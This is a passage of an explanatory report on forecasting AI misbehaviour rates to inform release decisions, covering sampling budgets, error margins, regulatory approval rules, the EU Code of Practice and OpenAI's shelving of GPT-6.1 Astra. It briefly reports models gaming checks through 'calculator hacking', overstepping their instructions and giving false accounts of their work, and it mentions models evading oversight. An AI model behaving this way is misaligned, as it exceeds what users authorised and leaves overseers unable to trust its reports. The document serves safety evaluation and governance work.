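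Testers who measure one prompt precisely may also learn little about the next. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst rewording it was 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. A tester with a limited budget will usually learn more from new prompts than from more replies to the same one.

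They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. If 1% of test prompts exceed some danger level, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The forecasts closely matched the actual results, but this was easier than forecasting the worst cases after a release. The forecasts covered little more than twice as many requests as the estimates did, and because the split was random, nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups.

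The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They chose prompts likely to cause failures because failures on ordinary prompts are too rare to check the estimates against brute-force sampling. They left estimating failures across everyday use to future work. If that works, the estimates could replace the single-sentence probabilities in Jones and colleagues' method.

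### Dividing a fixed budget

Williams and colleagues suggest a simpler form of the same idea for deployment simulation, in which testers sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations produce 90% of the failures, and the overall rate is 10 per 100,000. The risky group then has a rate of 900 per 100,000. If a tester samples 10,000 conversations, half of them from the risky group, that half will contain about 45 failures, enough to measure the group's rate within 1.34x. But if the 5,000 ordinary conversations contain no failures, the 3/n bound on their rate is 60 per 100,000, so ordinary conversations could still produce more failures in total than risky ones.

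The same trade applies whenever a tester divides a budget among groups. Graders can label one reply for many kinds of misbehaviour, but each label costs money, and separate results for each language, profession or tool require dividing the replies themselves. Say that a developer can afford 2.4 million labels, and that every combination of misbehaviour and context has a failure rate of 10 per 100,000:

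| Combinations tested | Labels for each | Expected failures in each | Precision in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 240 | 1.13x |
| 10 | 240,000 | 24 | 1.5x |
| 30 | 80,000 | 8 | 2x |
| 100 | 24,000 | 2.4 | about 3.5x |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable with so few failures. For a fixed budget, the margin on the logarithm grows with the square root of the number of combinations, so testing four times as many combinations doubles the margin. Keeping the margin the same would require four times the budget.

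These margins apply to each combination separately. With 30 combinations, one or two results would fall outside their 95% margins by chance. To be 95% confident that all 30 measurements are within 2x, the tester needs about 21 failures in each combination instead of eight, which raises the total number of labels from 2.4 million to about 6.2 million.

A developer could avoid labelling so many items by reporting only the overall rate, but this can hide a serious error. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 for all 30 combinations, but one of them has a rate of 100. The overall rate is then 13, an error of 1.3x, which is within a tolerance of 1.5x. With 80,000 labels for that combination, the tester would see about 80 failures instead of the expected eight, so a 2x tolerance applied to each combination would catch the error.

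## Setting the tolerance from the deployment decision

Whether a 2x tolerance is worth checking depends on what someone will do with the result. Chan treats the standard for a good prediction as a key open question. A regulator could approach it by working out how large an error would change the release decision.

### A rule for approval

Suppose a regulator decides that a chatbot may tell users to stop taking a prescribed medicine in at most 20 of every 100,000 replies. That is the ceiling. The developer forecasts a rate of 10. Because the forecast may be too low, the regulator multiplies it by an error factor and approves the model only if:

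forecast rate × error factor < ceiling

With a factor of 1.5, the result is 15 and the regulator approves. With a factor of 3, the result is 30 and the regulator refuses. The model and the forecast are the same in both cases, so the factor determines the decision. A larger factor requires a wider safety margin between the forecast and the ceiling.

The rule also determines how much forecast error is acceptable. The ceiling is 20 per 100,000 and the forecast is 10, so approval is a mistake only if the forecast is too low by more than 2x. If the forecast were 2, it could be too low by up to 10x and approval would still be correct. If it were 18, an underestimate of just over 1.1x would make approval a mistake, and checking a forecast that precisely takes hundreds of observed failures. A single tolerance for every kind of misbehaviour would therefore be stricter than necessary for some kinds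 and too loose for others.

### Why the median error is too small a margin

A factor of 1.5x, OpenAI's median error, would be too small for about a quarter of forecasts if errors were equally common in both directions. Half of all errors are larger than the median, but only underestimates lead to wrong approvals.

In the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, including all nine that were off by more than 1.5x. A 1.5x margin would therefore have been too small for nine forecasts, a 2x margin for five, a 3x margin for three, and a 4x margin for one, the calculator hacking forecast, which was 21x too low.

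A wider margin also blocks more acceptable behaviour. The table applies the approval rule to each of the 20 forecasts separately, with a ceiling of 20 per 100,000. Using a single ceiling makes the trade-off easier to see, though no regulator would set the same one for hate and for needless requests for confirmation.

| Error factor | Approvals | Approvals where the real rate was above 20 | Refusals where the real rate was below 20 |
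|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Raising the factor from 1.5 to 3 prevents one wrong approval and adds four wrong refusals. The regulator would have needed a factor of about 12 to catch calculator hacking, because its forecast was 1.7. At that factor, the regulator would have approved one of the 20 behaviours, extremism, and refused nine whose real rates were below the ceiling.

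A regulator who wants a safer factor than the median error needs a record of actual errors, because large errors are evidently far more common than a bell curve on a logarithmic scale implies. If errors followed that curve, with a median of 1.5x and no bias, the standard deviation would be ln 1.5/0.6745 = 0.60, and only 5% of forecasts would be too low by more than e^(1.645 × 0.60), or 2.7x. An underestimate of 21x would occur about once in five million forecasts, yet one occurred among the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4.

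The regulator needs a long record of past forecasts. Suppose it sets the factor at the largest underestimate in n past forecasts and wants to be 95% confident that this covers at least 95% of future errors. The chance that all n errors fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. OpenAI's 60 forecasts for three releases would just be enough if they were independent, and the factor would then be at least 21. But they aren't independent, because one fault in the simulation can spoil many forecasts. Covering 99% of future errors with the same confidence would take 299 forecasts, or 15 releases with 20 forecasts each. By then OpenAI would have changed its methods many times, and the early errors might no longer be relevant.

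### Choosing the percentile

If underestimating a model's dangers costs more than overestimating them, as Chan suggests, the difference in cost determines which percentile the regulator needs. Say that a wrong approval costs L times as much as a wrong refusal, and that the model has a probability p of exceeding the ceiling. Approval has an expected cost of p × L and refusal has an expected cost of 1 − p, so approval is better only if:

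p < 1 / (1 + L)

If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the regulator should approve only when the chance of exceeding the ceiling is below 5%, so the error factor should cover 95% of cases. If it is 99 times as bad, the factor should cover 99%. If the behaviour is only a nuisance, such as needless requests for confirmation, the two mistakes might be about equally bad. The regulator could then correct the forecast for any known bias and add no further margin.

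This method does not work for catastrophes. If a wrong approval could do a million times as much harm as a delay, the factor would have to cover all but one case in a million, and no developer will ever have enough past forecasts to calculate it. The sample is also too small. If the ceiling for useful help with a biological weapon is one reply in 10 million, a simulation of 700,000 replies that finds no such help shows only that the rate is probably below 43 in 10 million, which is 43 times the ceiling even before allowing for forecasting error.

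Williams and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing for such risks. One option is to show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, in which case its willingness hardly matters. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this argument works only if the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, they have drawn out its full abilities, and a model that fails their test tasks is also unable to do the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find routes to harm that people have overlooked.

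Barnett and Thiergart also want forecasts of future models' abilities to be accurate enough to rely on. Developers could earn confidence through a good track record, but in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that none existed and that there might be too few generations of models left to build one before models became dangerous. OpenAI's 60 forecasts are the start of a record for everyday misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence of how well anyone can forecast dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, so under their proposal a missing track record would count against release.

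### Padded forecasts

If a regulator penalises only underestimates, developers can protect themselves by overestimating everything, as Chan warns. Suppose a team has to predict whether a model will succeed at each of 100 hacking tasks, and it answers "yes" every time. If the model succeeds at only 60, the team has overestimated it on the other 40 but faces no penalty, even though its predictions showed no understanding of the model.

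The approval rule changes the developer's incentive, because a high forecast can block the release. With a ceiling of 20 and a factor of 1.5, a forecast passes if it is below 13.3. A developer who expects a rate of 4 can pad the forecast to 13 and still get approval, while one who expects 15 is tempted to report 13. Penalising only underestimates would deter such underreporting, but the penalty could be applied only after release, when the real rate is known and users have already encountered the misbehaviour.

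One of Chan's two remedies is for the regulator to grade the reasoning as well as the forecast. A forecast of 13 backed by an analysis of past failures will then score better than the same forecast justified only by "to be cautious". This requires graders who can tell good reasoning from bad, but Chan is unsure whether regulators have the expertise and resources even to run the tests.

His other remedy is to look for developers who consistently overestimate across many tests. If honest forecasts are too high about half the time, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 would be too high is only about 2%. A regulator could treat that as a warning sign, but not as proof, because one flaw in a simulation can push many honest forecasts in the same direction.

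A scoring rule can also penalise underestimates more heavily without rewarding unlimited padding. Suppose the judge deducts 19 points for every unit by which a forecast is too low and one point for every unit by which it is too high. Per unit, a small increase in the forecast reduces the expected deduction by 19 points times the chance that the real rate is higher, and adds one point times the chance that it is lower. These balance when the chance of a higher rate is 5%, so the developer gets the best expected score by naming a rate it thinks the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A regulator who considers a wrong approval 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal needs that figure, and can compare it with the ceiling without adding a margin. The rule works only if developers care enough about the score not to lower a forecast that would otherwise lose them approval.

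### Responses between approval and refusal

When a developer's predictions are poor, a regulator could ask for more tests, as Chan suggests, or allow the release with extra safeguards such as stricter monitoring. It could also block release, or even further training, until the developer meets set conditions, such as doing well on a later prediction test.

The same responses suit a forecast that passes with a small error factor but fails with a large one. Such a forecast is like a result in the Basel Committee's amber zone, which lies between approval and an almost automatic penalty. If the ceiling is 20, a forecast of 5 passes with a factor of 3, so the regulator could allow a full release. A forecast of 10 passes with a factor of 1.5 but not with 3, so the regulator could allow a limited release. A forecast of 15 fails with both, so the developer would have to improve the model or produce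 better evidence.

A limited release lets a company use a smaller safety margin, because it can measure the failure rate directly. If a chatbot writes 100 million replies a day and the new model handles 1% of them, the new model writes a million. At a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, that produces about 100 failures in a day, enough to measure the rate to within about 1.2x. If the real rate is 35 per 100,000, users will see 350 failures that day instead of the 35,000 they would see in a full release. This works for harms that a company can tolerate in small numbers and stop quickly, but not for harms where a single reply could be disastrous, or for a model whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

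### Running more tests instead

Chan raises a doubt about his own proposal. A developer who isn't confident that its test results will hold in the real world could run a wider range of tests, without predicting anything. If those results also suggest that the model is safe, the developer might be justified in expecting safe behaviour in use, even if some results were surprising.

The objection is most convincing when the tests closely resemble real use. If a developer draws a large random sample of the requests users will send, the failure rate in the sample is good evidence of the rate in use, and an earlier guess adds nothing. Deployment simulation is largely consistent with this, since its forecasts come from running the model.

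Predictions add more to test results when a model will be used in ways the developer can't test. Imagine two companies whose models each fail 10 of 200 new tasks. One company named eight of its model's ten failures in advance because it knew that the model loses track of long instructions. The other expected its model to fail ten other tasks. The models performed equally well, but the first company has a better basis for saying what its model will do on untried tasks and for telling users which tasks to avoid.

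Asking for predictions also adds fairly little work, since the judge has to run the tests anyway to score them. The predictors need time to answer, and they must be kept from using the model until they have done so. But a few dozen tasks are too few to distinguish a well-informed team from a control group. Chan leaves open how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between predictions and further tests. For a decision about one model's rate of ordinary misbehaviour, further tests are probably the better use of the budget.

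### Which prediction serves which decision

The proposals differ partly because they would inform different decisions.

| What the developer predicts | Decision it can inform | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Whether to trust the developer's claims about how the model works | How often the model will cause harm |
| Task-level results | Which safeguards the model needs, and which tasks to give it | How often it will misuse its abilities |
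| Direction of change | Whether a new model can replace the current one | Whether either model is acceptable |
| Misbehaviour rates | Whether each kind of harm will stay below its ceiling | Harms too rare to appear in the sample |

The approval rule can't use an error measured in nats, because no formula converts it into a number of harmful replies. A regulator would have reason to demand accurate next-token probabilities only if its decision depended on the developer's account of the model's inner workings, such as a claim that the model has no hidden goal. Hubinger's objection applies even in that case.

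Before release, predictions of task-level results can show whether a developer knows which dangerous tasks its model can do. After release, an assessor can use them to decide which inputs the model should handle.

Williams and colleagues say the simplest question for a release decision is whether the new model misbehaves more or less than the current one. If the current model is acceptable and the new one misbehaves less, a company can release the new one without setting a ceiling or an error factor. However, considering only the direction of change can let small rises accumulate. If a company accepts a 10% rise as immaterial at each of ten releases, the final rate is 2.6 times the original, and most tests are too small to detect any one of those rises. A ceiling would prevent this accumulation, but it requires a forecast of the rate itself.

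### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a rule much like the one above, but without numbers. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to release a model only if they judge these risks acceptable. Each company chooses and justifies its own criteria, and must confirm the document containing them at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

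The Code requires a company to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past forecasts were often wrong should therefore leave more room than one with a good record. But the Code doesn't specify whether accuracy means the median error, the worst error or something in between. For OpenAI's forecasts, the median error was 1.5x and the worst was 21x.

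The Code's provisions on estimating, accepting and reporting risk set no numerical limit on prediction error and don't require a numerical forecast. A company may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", and a numerical tolerance, such as a factor of three, can't be applied to those labels. The Code also defines its risk levels mainly by what a model can do. Companies may add measures of how a model tends to behave, such as misbehaviour rates, but they don't have to.

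It does ask for one kind of prediction. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached by their existing models. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The provision sets no standard of accuracy, although the dates would be easy to score afterwards.

The EU's AI Office does get material it could use to build a stricter test. Before releasing a model, companies must send it a report that justifies the decision, describes the safety margin, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Companies must also keep monitoring the model after release, and the AI Office could compare what they find with these reports. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the company must act before it proceeds. Its options resemble Chan's graded responses and include restricting the model's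 release, adding safeguards, and withdrawing or recalling the model.

### What company policies require

Companies' own safety policies also make release conditional on tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, reports that the policies set conditions for halting development and release when a company's safeguards are too weak for the risks. Barnett and Thiergart describe how the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in 2024. Each company chose tasks that stood in for a dangerous activity and tried to get the model to do them. If the model succeeded, the company had to take some action, such as withholding the model. The procedure did not consider whether the company had predicted the result, so a bad forecast could not stop a release.

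OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. A prediction test built only on public chats would miss that internal use, which is one reason OpenAI simulates its staff's coding tasks.

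OpenAI's researchers set no maximum error for those simulations or for the chat forecasts. They preregistered tests of whether the forecasts beat simpler methods, but beating those methods doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate enough for a release decision. Williams and colleagues concede that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

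*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For ordinary misbehaviour, a safety case could state the ceiling, the forecast, the error factor and the past errors that justify the factor. Outsiders could then challenge each figure separately, which they cannot do when a company says only that it considers the risk acceptable.

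### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Most of the public explanation came from an interview that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

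The evidence OpenAI described was a comparison with the previous model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. The press accounts mention no forecast of how often users would encounter the behaviour, no ceiling on that rate and no allowance for error in predicting it. OpenAI may have had such figures, but it didn't use them to explain the decision.

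However, the rule can't have depended only on whether a model did worse than the last one. In July, OpenAI's simulations had shown GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping its instructions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI went ahead with Sol. Someone at OpenAI must have judged that the later model's behaviour was bad enough to exceed some limit.

The decision also involved a trade-off between stopping too early and overstepping the permitted scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A single average score might have hidden the overreach behind the improvement in persistence, but a separate ceiling for each behaviour would have flagged it.

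Forecasting error matters little when the forecast is far above the ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 and the forecast is 200, the regulator should refuse unless the forecast could be ten times too high. Error matters most in close cases, and "didn't quite meet the bar" may describe one. If the forecast is 22 and could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the real rate could be from about 15 to 33. Refusing is still sensible if a wrong approval would do more harm than a delay, even though the model might have been acceptable.

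If a developer wrongly refuses to release a model, public use won't reveal the mistake, because an unreleased model has no real-world rate to compare with the forecast. Developers who score their forecasts only after release will learn how often they wrongly approved a model, but not how often they wrongly refused one. Limited trials of refused models, where the possible harm is small and reversible, would fill part of that gap.
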